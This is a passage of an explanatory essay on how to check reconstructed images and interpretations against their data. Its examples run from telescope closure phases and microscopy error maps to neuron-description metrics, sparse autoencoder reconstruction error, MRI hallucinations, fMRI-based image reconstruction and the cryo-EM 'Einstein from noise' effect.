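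Amplitudes have a similar safeguard that needs four stations. If A₁₂ is the amplitude for stations 1 and 2, the closure amplitude is A₁₂A₃₄ / (A₁₃A₂₄). If one station records only half the signal, the numerator and denominator are both halved, so the ratio doesn't change. The Large Millimeter Telescope in Mexico began observing M87 in the evening, when daytime heat can still distort its dish. Some of its amplitudes came out too low, but the closure quantities stayed stable.

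This robustness comes with a loss of information, since seven stations give 21 phases at a time but only 15 independent closure phases. The lost information includes the source's position on the sky, because moving the whole image adds phases that also cancel around every triangle.

Closure phases can also test the measurements before anyone makes an image. Two of the telescopes, ALMA and APEX, are 2.6 kilometers apart in Chile. In a triangle with a telescope in Arizona, the two long sides measure nearly the same phase with opposite signs, and the short side cannot resolve the bright core of M87. So the closure phase should be close to zero whatever the core looks like, and it was on all four days of observation.

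### Blurring a sharp image back

Light microscopists can make the comparison by eye. An ordinary light microscope blurs details smaller than about a quarter of a micrometer. Super-resolution methods can show smaller details, for example by recording fluorescent molecules as they blink and calculating each one's position. But the calculation can merge structures or leave them out. SQUIRREL, a 2018 program, checks for such errors. *NanoJ*, a paper on the toolbox that includes SQUIRREL, explains that the super-resolution image and an ordinary image of the same region should contain the same structure at different resolutions.

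SQUIRREL aligns the two images, then searches for the blur and the brightness scaling that make the sharp image most like the ordinary one. It applies both to the sharp image and subtracts the images pixel by pixel to produce an error map. It also computes the root-mean-square difference and the correlation between the images as overall scores.

The program's developers tried it on microtubules, thin filaments that help give a cell its shape. The largest mismatches were around crossings and overlaps, where so many molecules glow close together that the software has trouble separating them. To test whether the error map could reveal a missing structure, they traced the filaments and simulated two images. The ordinary image contained every filament, and the super-resolution image left one out. The error map clearly showed the missing filament.

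The ordinary image also limits which errors the comparison can find. In simulations of a small ring of eight molecules, SQUIRREL could measure errors down to about 150 nanometers, which is coarser than the detail that many super-resolution methods aim for. It also cannot detect depth errors. A sharper reference can reveal more artifacts. The developers compared several super-resolution methods on parts of the vaccinia virus less than 200 nanometers apart and found artifacts that the ordinary image could not reveal.

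Another weakness is that SQUIRREL usually estimates the blur from the images themselves. If a method drew every filament too thin, a slightly wider blur could hide much of the error. *Fluorescence radial fluctuation enables two-photon super-resolution microscopy* notes that eSRRF, a newer reconstruction program, chooses its settings automatically using SQUIRREL's score and a measure of resolution. This may well produce better images, but a low error is then weaker evidence that an image is accurate, because the software chose its settings partly to reduce that error.

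### Images that fit perfectly and are wrong

Structure in the null space passes all these checks, as the wrong images (5, 5) and (10, 0) matched the reading of 10 exactly.

The same thing can happen with a blur. Suppose a microscope replaces each pixel with half its own brightness plus a quarter of each neighbor's. A long row of pixels with brightness 8, 2, 8, 2 and so on then becomes 5 everywhere except at its ends, just as a row that was 5 throughout would. If a super-resolution method turned a smooth filament into a string of beads this fine, blurring its output would reproduce the ordinary image exactly, and the error map would be blank. Someone would need to know the true object to tell that the beads were false, as in the hallucination maps of Bhadra and colleagues.

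A good fit is also weaker evidence that an image is correct when the method optimizes for fit. The EHT's objective includes χ², so a χ² near 1 mainly shows that the search worked and that at least one image satisfies both the data and the prior. The check is better at rejecting images than at confirming them, and the EHT team used it to discard settings in its surveys of imaging parameters.

### Predicting a unit's activations

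Researchers have to turn a feature visualization into a description, such as "this unit detects fur", before they can make predictions from it. They can then predict the unit's activations on new inputs and compare the predictions with the real values. In one respect, this is a harder test than checking a telescope image's residual, because the new inputs weren't used to produce the description.

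Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that 19 earlier studies scored descriptions in essentially this way, although their procedures looked very different. Each can be written as a comparison of two lists with one entry per input. One list contains the unit's activations, and the other gives the degree to which the described concept is present, according to human raters, existing labels or a language model. The score is some measure of how well the lists agree.

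The choice of measure matters a great deal. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In their terms, recall is the share of activating inputs that show the concept, and precision is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that both show the concept and activate the unit by the number that do either.

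| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, the description "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, so neither measure alone can show that "pet" is the better description. This is a serious problem for a very common evaluation, in which researchers show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. That evaluation measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

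Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks, which both start with a correct description and damage it. The Missing Labels Test deletes half of the description's positive labels at random, and the Extra Labels Test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many. A usable measure should give the damaged description a lower score. They ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on idealized units that match a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of the units in each test.

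Only five of the 18 measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed because it never dropped when the team added false labels, and precision failed because it dropped for only 46% of real units when the team deleted true labels. Accuracy, rank correlation and the difference in mean activation between inputs with and without the concept also failed.

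Most of the failures happen because units activate rarely. Suppose a unit responds to 10 inputs out of 100,000, and an overly broad description predicts 20, including the right 10. The description's accuracy is 99.99%, but its IoU is 0.5. This problem is especially likely with sparse autoencoder features, since training pushes them to be inactive on most inputs.

Even a good measure can fail on a badly chosen sample. To reduce labeling, Bricken and colleagues, among others, scored descriptions on a mixture of strongly activating and random inputs. With this sampling, ordinary correlation dropped for only 60% of real units in the Extra Labels Test, compared with 99.9% with even sampling. A few dozen random inputs will almost never include the rare cases where an overly broad description is wrong.

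The framework also casts doubt on some of the experiments with people. In the task used by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants choose which of two photographs activates a unit more. Oikarinen and colleagues classify this task as roughly a measure called AUC, which failed the Extra Labels Test. A participant who thinks a dog unit detects all animals will still choose correctly whenever the other photograph shows no animal. High accuracy therefore doesn't mean that participants understood where a unit stops responding.

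Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. In a separate comparison, the team used units whose correct descriptions were known, such as those in the output layer, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, recall 0.67 and rank correlation only 0.09. Precision had failed a sanity check but scored 0.80, almost the same as F1 and IoU, which both scored 0.81.

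Descriptions have something like a null space too. If cows and grass appear only together in the test photographs, as in the earlier example of the grass detector, the descriptions "cow" and "grass" get identical scores. Astronomers can't rearrange the sky to tell two explanations apart, but a researcher can show the network a meadow without cows. It is harder to know which pictures to make in general. Generating pictures of cows tests only whether cows activate the unit, not what else does. Oikarinen and colleagues found that, for this reason, evaluations based on generated inputs favor descriptions that are too narrow.

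### Deleting the pixels that a map marks

An attribution map for a single input implies that changing the marked pixels should change the network's output more than changing the others. Researchers usually test this with two curves, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes pixels in order of their importance on the map and records the network's score after each step. For an insertion curve, the researcher starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly as pixels are removed and rise quickly as they are added. The area under each curve summarizes it as one number.

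For example, with the earlier unit x₁ + 0.9·x₂ and the input (0, 10), the gradient map ranks the first pixel higher, while the map that multiplies each weight by the pixel's value ranks the second higher. Removing a pixel means replacing it with some value, and the table gives the unit's activation when that value is black (0) or gray (5).

| Map and replacement | Original | One pixel removed | Both removed |
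|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, black | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Weight × value, black | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, gray | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| Weight × value, gray | 9 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

With black as the replacement color, the second map is clearly better, because removing its top pixel removes the whole activation. With gray, the second map still has the lower curve, but replacing the whole image leaves the activation higher than it was at the start. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the replacement among the choices that affect such tests, along with how many pixels to change at a time and whether to track the score of the predicted class or the correct one.

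A measure called infidelity is closer to an astronomer's residual. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the map predicts and the actual change. For this unit, the gradient map has an infidelity of zero, since the weights 1 and 0.9 predict the effect of any change exactly. The other map, (0, 9), predicts a drop of 9 when the second pixel loses one unit of brightness, but the real drop is 0.9. The two tests therefore rank the maps in opposite orders. Neither test is wrong, because the gradient map describes how sensitive the unit is to each pixel, while the other map describes how much each pixel contributed.

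A more basic flaw of deletion and insertion, and the best known, is that the altered images can be unlike anything in the training data. If a photograph has hundreds of black squares in it, the network's confidence may drop because the picture is strange, not because the missing pixels mattered. Sarpong and Commey report that this effect alone can account for a map's apparent success. The forward model is exact here, since the researcher runs the real network, but the results may reveal little about how the network handles ordinary photographs.

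One response, called ROAR, removes the marked pixels from all the training images, trains a new network on them, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. Because the new network is trained on the altered images, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But training a network for every test takes a lot of computation, and the new network may rely on different pixels than the network the map was meant to explain. Another response is to fill the gaps realistically. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes this after finding that existing tests were often poor at separating valid attribution methods from random maps. The filling comes from a generative model, though, so the result also depends on that model's prior.

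Other results suggest treating high scores cautiously. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), ROAR, deletion and insertion rank attribution methods differently, and a deliberately absurd method called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing measures. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that a high insertion score does not show that the altered image takes the same path through the network as the original. The paths may differ, as Geirhos and colleagues found with feature visualizations.

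### Putting an SAE's reconstruction back

An SAE already produces a prediction of its data, the reconstructed activation vector. Researchers usually report how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction explains. They can also run the rest of the network on the reconstruction instead of the real activations and measure how much worse the network performs.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) call this loss in performance the splice cost and measure it as a rise in cross-entropy, which is lower when a language model gives the correct next word (or piece of a word) a higher probability. If the reconstruction raises cross-entropy from 2.5 to 2.6, an increase of only 4%, the model gives the correct continuation about 10% less probability on average.

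Explained variance can make an SAE look more accurate than it is. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but most of that variance lay along a single direction, because a few activations in such models are enormous. Outside that direction, the SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained, and the figure ranged from 12% to 33% across the models they tested. For example, if one direction has a variance of 999 and all the others together have 1, an SAE that reconstructs the first perfectly and misses a third of the rest still explains 99.97%. When Delisle and Tan handled the main direction separately and trained SAEs only on the rest, putting the reconstruction back into the models harmed them up to 44% less. The EHT's χ² is less prone to being dominated by a strong signal, because it divides each error by that measurement's noise.

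Some SAEs have a smaller gap. For several widely used public collections, the error outside the main direction was only 2% to 5% higher than the reported error. In Gemma Scope 2, a collection from Google, it was about twice the reported error.

The choice of baseline can also make an SAE's performance look better. A common score, "loss recovered", compares the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE's reconstruction with the increase from replacing the activations with a baseline, such as zero or their average. Suppose again that the reconstruction raises the loss from 2.5 to 2.6. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 12.5, the score is 99%. If setting them to their average raises it only to 4.5, the score is 95%. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that different studies use different baselines, so their percentages aren't comparable.

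Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the features are right. The earlier example rebuilt the activation vector (3, 3) exactly in two ways, and putting either reconstruction back into the network would leave its behavior unchanged. The survey describes an experiment with artificial data in which two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 true directions.

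The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct is sometimes called its dark matter. Astronomers expect a remainder of roughly known size, because their measurements contain noise. Network activations have no measurement noise, so there is no equivalent of χ² = 1, the level of error that noise alone would explain. Everything left over is either something the network computed or an error introduced by the SAE.

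*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* discusses several possible sources of the remainder, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some features may be too rare for the SAE to have learned. Others may be active all the time, which a sparsity penalty discourages, or may lie on curves that a few straight directions approximate poorly. The SAE may also have learned the right directions but underestimate the feature values along them, because an ℓ1 penalty favors smaller values.

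A larger SAE explains more of the variance, but only up to a point. The survey quotes a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to SAEs for one layer of the model Gemma 2 9B: with d features, the unexplained share of the variance is 0.186 + 2.708·d^(−0.317). This gives about 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for 64 times as many. Under the formula, the share never drops below 18.6%, but that limit is an extrapolation and may not apply to other kinds of SAE.

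Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the remainder from the original activations with a linear formula. Their average R² (1 for perfect prediction, 0 for none) ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 depending on the SAE. Part of the remainder is therefore not random, though it may not be interpretable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) suggests that some of this predictable part may arise because general-purpose SAEs lack room for the features of every specialized subject. SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller remainder on such text than general-purpose ones did, and less of that remainder was linearly predictable.

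The importance of the remainder depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Circuit tracing, a 2025 method also covered in the survey, follows influence from a language model's input to its output through sparse features and counts whatever those features miss as error. With 10 million features in an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence passed through the error terms. Researchers who applied the method to a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

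## Images completed by a learned prior

Regularizers that favor sparse or smooth images cause errors that an experienced viewer can often recognize, such as isolated spikes or soft edges. Errors are harder to spot when the prior is a neural network trained on earlier images. The network fills gaps in the data with the kind of detail found in its training images, so a false blood vessel in a scan looks just like a real one.

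In the two-pixel example, suppose the first pixel was four times as bright as the second in every training object. When the instrument reads 10, the network returns (8, 2). This is correct if the object is (8, 2), and much better than the smallest-norm image, (5, 5). But the object (2, 8) also gives a reading of 10, so the network returns (8, 2) for it too. That image fits the data exactly and looks normal, but the bright spot is in the wrong place.

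In a more visible case, *FB-GDM* (2026) blurred 30 ordinary photographs and reconstructed them with a generative model trained only on faces. One existing method, DPS, put facial features on a cat and turned parts of a cabin's roof into face-like patterns. The paper's own method used the same face model but was robust to the unfamiliar photographs, so the result depends on both the prior and how the method balances it against the data.

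### Mapping the hallucinations

An ordinary error map is the reconstruction minus the true object, so it mixes hallucinations with artifacts from other causes. Bhadra and colleagues separate them by splitting both images into a measured component and a null component, as the earlier object (8, 2) splits into (5, 5) and (3, −3).

Suppose the true object is (2, 8) and a network returns (9, 3). This reconstruction would give a reading of 12. Its measured component is the smallest-norm image with that reading, (6, 6), and subtracting this from the reconstruction leaves a null component of (3, −3).

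| | Whole image | Measured component | Null component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | (9, 3) | (6, 6) | (3, −3) |
| True object | (2, 8) | (5, 5) | (−3, 3) |
| Difference | (7, −5) | (1, 1) | (6, −6) |

The difference between the null components, (6, −6), is the null-space hallucination map. It shows that the network put too much brightness in the first pixel and too little in the second, an error no measurement could have corrected. The (1, 1) is a separate error, because the image doesn't fit the reading.

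The formal definition also sets the map to zero wherever the reconstruction's null component is zero. The image (5, 5) therefore contains no hallucination in this strict sense, although it did in the looser sense used earlier. Bhadra and colleagues reason that the smallest-norm image uses no prior to fill in the null component. It can still have artifacts, because it leaves that component out.

To find the structures most likely to mislead a viewer, they smooth the map, keep the highest 5% of its values and discard patches smaller than 100 pixels. In one brain image, every reconstruction method they tried produced the same false structure. It appeared in the processed error maps but not in the processed hallucination maps, because it came from errors in the simulated measurements.

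Bhadra and colleagues used the maps to compare three methods on simulated MRI data with two thirds of the measurements missing. The first was a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, trained on 2,500 images of adult brains. The second used total variation. The third fitted an untrained network to each scan separately, so only the network's structure acted as a prior. The test images showed either similar adult brains or the brains of children from an epilepsy surgery dataset, scanned on different machines. The table gives the median structural similarity (SSIM) to the true image within the regions that the hallucination maps marked. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

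| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

On unfamiliar brains, the U-Net lost its advantage but was not much worse than the other methods. However, it could make a different kind of mistake. In one child's scan, it added distinct structures that neither other method produced.

A hospital can't make a null-space hallucination map of a patient, because that requires a true image of the patient to compare against, which the hospital doesn't have. The measurement-space map, (1, 1) in the example, needs only the data, but a method can remove the errors this map shows by forcing its images to fit the measurements. Hallucination maps are useful for testing a method on known objects, but they can't be used to certify an individual image.

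### What radiologists found

MRI researchers can test a reconstruction method by making a full scan, discarding some of the data, and reconstructing the image from the rest. The full scan then serves as a good approximation of the truth. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to reconstruct brain scans in this way from a quarter or an eighth of the data. Eight groups submitted 19 entries. The organizers chose the finalists by SSIM, and six radiologists then compared the finalists' images with the full scans without knowing which team had made them.

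The radiologists noticed several hallucinations. One network added a false vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another drew a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. Some networks turned abnormalities into normal-looking structures, such as vessels or brain folds. This last mistake is especially dangerous because nothing in the image would prompt a doctor to look again.

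All these images had high SSIM scores, but the score was a poor guide to whether an image was safe to use. The winning team's average SSIM fell only from 0.964 with a quarter of the data to 0.952 with an eighth, yet several radiologists said that none of the images made from an eighth would be acceptable. A false vessel covers few pixels, so it hardly changes an average over the whole image. The score was still useful for ranking the finalists, since the one with the highest SSIM also got the best average ranking from the radiologists in 16 of 18 cases.

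The networks had been trained on Siemens data. Many also failed on data from GE scanners unless they were modified, only because the GE files lacked some extra samples that Siemens files include. Networks can hallucinate even in images of objects like those used in training. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) cites theoretical work by Gottschling and colleagues on this problem.

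Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic, quantitative way to detect hallucinations. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) caused generative models to hallucinate by making small, noise-like changes to the input. Traditional measures of image quality could not reliably detect these hallucinations.

### Are learned methods less stable?

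The search for such changes began with the concern that learned methods might be unusually fragile. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, proposed three tests, which they offered to researchers and to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. If A is the forward model, f the network and y the data, the first test looks for a small change r to the object that makes

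‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

as large as possible. The second checks whether small added details survive reconstruction, and the third whether more data improve the image.

Antun and colleagues tested six networks for MRI or CT. One of them, Deep MRI, preserved added details well, but tiny changes gradually turned its images from excellent to unrecognizable. A doctor would notice the damage from the largest changes, but the smallest change, which was invisible in the original image, produced a false structure that looked physically plausible. Another network, Ell 50, lost all the added details, and its images got worse when it received more data than it had been trained for. The same tiny changes hardly affected classical methods based on sparsity, and Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically makes reconstruction unstable.

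Antun and colleagues' comparison was uneven because they searched for changes that harmed each network, then applied the same changes to the classical method. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021), Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel ran a separate search for each method on ten knee images. Changes designed for a U-Net had only a mild effect on the classical method, as Antun and colleagues had found. But changes designed for the classical method damaged its images considerably and had little effect on the U-Net. The search may miss the worst possible change, so these results can't reliably rank the methods.

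Darestani and colleagues also found that trained and untrained methods lost similar amounts of accuracy on unfamiliar data. Even an untrained method has settings that someone tuned on a particular dataset. In real scans, the neural networks recovered small signs of disease better than the classical method did.

This is good evidence against the claim that only learned methods are fragile. It doesn't show that errors from learned and other methods are equally easy to recognize. Two images can be equally inaccurate, but one may be visibly blurred while the other contains a convincing false vessel. Theory also leaves open how stable learned methods can be. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) notes strong theoretical evidence that networks can't be both stable and highly accurate, but proves that they can be robust when the data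 are already noisy.

### Pictures reconstructed from brain activity

Some neuroscientists do work closer to interpretability, using learned priors to make pictures of internal states. They record a person's brain activity with functional MRI (fMRI) while the person looks at a photograph, then try to reconstruct the photograph from the recording. Typically, a model called a translator converts the activity into the features that a neural network uses to represent images, and a generator turns those features into a picture.

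In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two such methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both use diffusion models, which generate realistic images and can follow a text description. For comparison, the team used iCNN, an older method from their own laboratory. It adjusts an image until the features an image-recognition network computes from it match those decoded from the brain.

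All three methods did fairly well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to everyday photographs. The team then tested them on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test images belong to different categories from its training images and include simple geometric shapes. The diffusion-based methods still produced realistic pictures, even for the shapes, but the pictures looked very different from what the person had seen. The iCNN pictures were less polished but consistently resembled the originals.

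The two datasets gave such different results partly because the photographs in the first are less varied than they seem. Their captions form only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the same clusters appear in the training and test sets. A linear translator can produce only weighted sums of the features in its training data. If all its training pictures showed airplanes or giraffes, it would turn the brain's response to a triangle into some mixture of airplane and giraffe, and the generator would make the mixture look real. When Shirakawa and colleagues withheld a whole cluster from training, the translator often failed to identify that cluster in any test.

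They also tested the generators on the true features of a photograph, which ruled out errors from reading the brain. The diffusion-based methods returned pictures with the right subject but a different appearance, while iCNN returned a picture close to the original. A diffusion-based picture could therefore have the wrong details even if the translator were perfect.

In one test, the team removed all information about the photographs from the brain data by shuffling each voxel's values (a voxel is a small volume of the brain) among the test images, independently of the other voxels. For each photograph, they then generated five pictures with StableDiffusionReconstruction and kept the one most similar to the photograph, as the method's developers had done. Some of the results were still convincing, because there were only a few kinds of picture and one of the five would often match by chance.

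Realism is weak evidence of accuracy when a generator can make anything look realistic. Suppose 20 out of 100 reconstructions are accurate and all 20 look realistic. If only 4 of the other 80 look realistic, 83% of the realistic reconstructions are accurate. If 72 of the 80 look realistic, the share drops to 22%.

A common score can be misleading too. In pairwise identification, a reconstruction passes if it is more similar to the correct photograph than to another one from the test set. Shirakawa and colleagues calculate that if there are k equally common categories, and a method recovers the category perfectly but nothing else, its expected accuracy is

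0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)

This gives 75% for two categories and 95% for ten, although the method cannot tell one giraffe from another.

The score is even less informative if it uses the same features that the method optimized. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed a study of imagined pictures. Reconstructions from one set of features identified the target about 75% of the time when compared using those features, but were near chance when compared by pixels. The original study had also credited its results to a new sampling procedure, based on an experiment that tested the effect of the image generator instead. When the reanalysis turned off only the sampling, the pictures barely changed.

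Newer methods have the same weakness to different degrees. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) withheld one broad concept at a time, such as animals, from a person's training data. They then used object detectors to check whether the reconstructions contained the right objects. One method, MindEye2, recovered 44% of the objects when the concept was in the training data and 10% when it wasn't, while a standard identification score fell only from 93% to 84%. Another method, Brain-IT, recovered 50% with the concept and 31% without it. When the training data also included artificial brain responses to pictures of the missing concept, MindEye2 recovered 29%, so broader training data can reduce the problem.

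### Measuring how much comes from the brain

A direct way to separate the brain's contribution from the generator's is to keep the generator and its random noise the same and change only the brain data. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) proposes a measure based on this called neural dependence, which is the average score with the correct brain data minus the average score with data from a different trial.

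The choice of replacement trial affects what the test can show. Suppose a method scores 0.90 with the correct data, and guessing would score 0.50. If the person was looking at a giraffe and the replacement data come from an airplane trial, the score might drop to 0.50. This shows that the picture depends on the brain data, but perhaps only for its category. If the replacement data come from a trial with a different giraffe and the score drops only to 0.80, then 0.10 of the 0.40 above chance depends on the particular giraffe.

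Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated the measure, and they warn that even a clear drop with another giraffe would not prove that every visible detail came from the brain. They looked for similar controls in ten studies. One reported a control fully, and five did so partly. None reported giving the generator the true features to check whether it reproduced the original image.

### Feature visualizations made with generative models

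A generative model can make feature visualizations more realistic in much the same way, with the unit under study taking the place of the brain data. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2016 by searching over the inputs of a generator network instead of over pixels. If G(z) is the image that the generator makes from the input z, the search maximizes the activation

a(G(z))

The results look natural because the search can only choose among images that the generator can draw.

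This restriction can determine the whole picture. Suppose the earlier unit, x₁ + 0.9·x₂, is paired with a generator that can produce only images proportional to (0.6, 0.8), with a norm of at most 1. The search returns (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 1.32, close to the maximum of 1.35 without the generator. A viewer would conclude that the unit prefers the second pixel, although its weight on the first is larger. The search would return the same picture for a unit that computed x₁ + 0.1·x₂, so a viewer could not use the pictures to tell the two units apart.

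A learned prior can also help recover real information. In one test in their 2024 study, Shirakawa and colleagues reconstructed photographs from the activations those photographs produced in VGG19, a 19-layer image-recognition network. Changing pixels directly gave recognizable results up to about the 11th layer, while a generator trained on natural images extended this to the 15th. The generator itself contained no information about which photograph to produce, so a close match suggests that the 15th layer still retained much of the photograph's information. The team could check the match only because they had the original photographs, whereas a visualization of a unit has no original to compare it with.

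More recently, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied feature visualization to a diffusion model itself, studying SAE features in a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They first generated an image while strengthening the chosen feature inside the model, then changed a compressed version of this image in 100 small steps to raise the feature's activation. Every search they tried without the starting image ended in noise.

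For one feature, the search produced a human figure at two of the three stages of image generation examined, and a plain image resembling the starting image at the third. The training images that activated this feature also contained people. For another feature, the search produced diagonal strokes. The training images that activated it had little in common except a diagonal composition, which would have been hard to notice without the visualization. The starting images for both features were mostly plain gray-blue or gray-beige, so the search apparently added the figure and made the strokes clearer.

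These examples are encouraging but not conclusive. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the settings and judged the images by eye, and reported the better of two noise settings for each feature. This favors clear pictures, much as keeping the best of five did for brain data. The diagonal strokes also activated their feature at up to 10.6, against a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use, so the model may process them quite differently from ordinary images.

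The brain studies suggest a better comparison. In this method, the starting image and the search use the same feature. A researcher could instead start from an image made for a different feature, such as one for roses, and search for the human-figure feature. If a person still appeared, it would have come from the search rather than the starting image. Searching for the rose feature from the human-figure feature's starting image would show whether people appear even when the search targets roses.

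The equivalent test for a unit in an image classifier keeps the generator and its random starting point the same and changes only the unit. Details that appear for every unit probably come from the generator. The most informative replacement is a closely related unit, just as another giraffe was more informative than an airplane. If the units for two dog breeds both give a dog on a lawn, the picture may show what dogs usually look like in photographs without showing what distinguishes the units. The comparison can't rule out that both units respond to the lawn.

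To find out, the researcher can measure the unit's response to each detail, which is impossible for a patient's missing MRI data. For the linear unit x₁ + 0.9·x₂, the picture (0.6, 0.8) splits into two parts. The first, about (0.73, 0.66), is proportional to the weights and produces the whole activation. The generator added the second, about (−0.13, 0.14), which produces none. This is similar to splitting a reconstruction into measured and null components, but here the researcher needs only the unit's weights, not a hidden true image.

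In a deep network, no such split holds for every image, so the researcher has to remove details one at a time. If replacing the lawn with sand leaves the unit's activation unchanged, the activation did not depend on the lawn in that picture. A drop in activation is harder to interpret, for the same reason as in deletion tests, so trying several backgrounds is worthwhile.

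## Running the method where there is nothing to find

A null control means running the full method on a case that contains nothing the method is supposed to find. If a clear picture still appears, it came from the method. Shirakawa and colleagues ran such a control by shuffling the brain data, and they still got some convincing pictures. In a more extreme case from microscopy, pure noise produced a portrait.

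### Einstein from noise

In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of a molecule in a thin layer of ice and image them with an electron beam. The beam has to be weak because electrons destroy the molecules, so each image is mostly noise. Averaging thousands of images makes the molecule visible, but the copies lie at different positions and angles, so software has to align the images first. It often does this by trying many shifts and rotations of each image and keeping the combination that correlates best with a reference, a picture of what the molecule should look like.

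In 2009, Shatsky and colleagues used a photograph of Albert Einstein as the reference for 1,000 images of pure white noise. The result, reprinted in *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, is a recognizable portrait of Einstein.

An example with three pixels shows why. Suppose the reference is (1, 0, 0), and each noise image consists of three random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The software can shift an image in a circle, so that a pixel leaving one end comes back at the other. A noise image matches the reference best when its largest value comes first, so the software shifts (0.2, −0.5, 1.1) to (1.1, 0.2, −0.5). After the software has shifted every image this way, the first pixel of their average is about 0.85, the mean of the largest of three such random numbers. The three values add up to zero on average, so the other two pixels are about −0.42 each. The average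 image, (0.85, −0.42, −0.42), has one bright pixel on an evenly dark background, like the reference.

Using more images makes this worse, because averaging removes only the random scatter around the wrong answer and so leaves a cleaner copy of the reference. The same happens in larger pictures. As the number of noise images grows, the phases of the average's Fourier components converge to those of the reference, and these phases determine the positions of edges and shapes in a picture.

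Before aligning anything, the software has to find the molecules in much larger images called micrographs, which is called particle picking. *Structure from Noise* (Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory, 2025) shows that this step can create structure too, by a different mechanism. A template-matching picker compares each patch of a micrograph with several views of the expected molecule and keeps the patches that score above a threshold. Suppose there is one template, and its scores on noise have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 3, the picker keeps about one patch in 740, and the kept patches have an average score of about 3.3. Any variation in the patches that doesn't affect the score still averages to zero, so the average of the kept patches is the template multiplied by 3.3, even though the software never shifted or rotated a patch.

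Balanov and colleagues prove that under standard conditions, the averaged images and three-dimensional reconstructions made from such patches converge toward the templates. Their proof assumes independent white noise and leaves out the alignment that real software performs, so they also tested RELION, a standard program. They searched 1,000 micrographs of pure noise, using 20 views of a malaria parasite's ribosome as templates, and collected 200,000 "particles". RELION then sorted and averaged these without a starting reference, and the averages still closely resembled the 20 views. In a three-dimensional version of the experiment, the reconstruction had a correlation of 0.9 with the template.

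Testing only the averaging step would have revealed no problem, because the bias was already in the patches. A null control therefore has to begin with the raw data. Topaz, a picker that uses a neural network trained on labeled examples instead of templates, also produced reproducible artifacts from noise, although there is no comparable theory for it yet. When the micrographs contained real but very faint particles, the reconstructions could mix true features with features of the template, which would be much harder to detect than Einstein's face.

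### The disputed HIV structure

This danger became the subject of a public dispute in 2013. *Molecular architecture of the uncleaved HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (Mao, Castillo-Menendez and colleagues, 2013) described the protein complex that HIV uses to enter cells, at a claimed resolution of about 6 ångströms (Å), or 0.6 nanometers. Henderson, van Heel and Subramaniam each published a critical letter. Van Heel's was titled *Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise*, and the title of Henderson's referred to Einstein from noise. Mao's team defended its structures in *Reply to Subramaniam, van Heel, and Henderson* (2013), and the images later became public, so others could test them.

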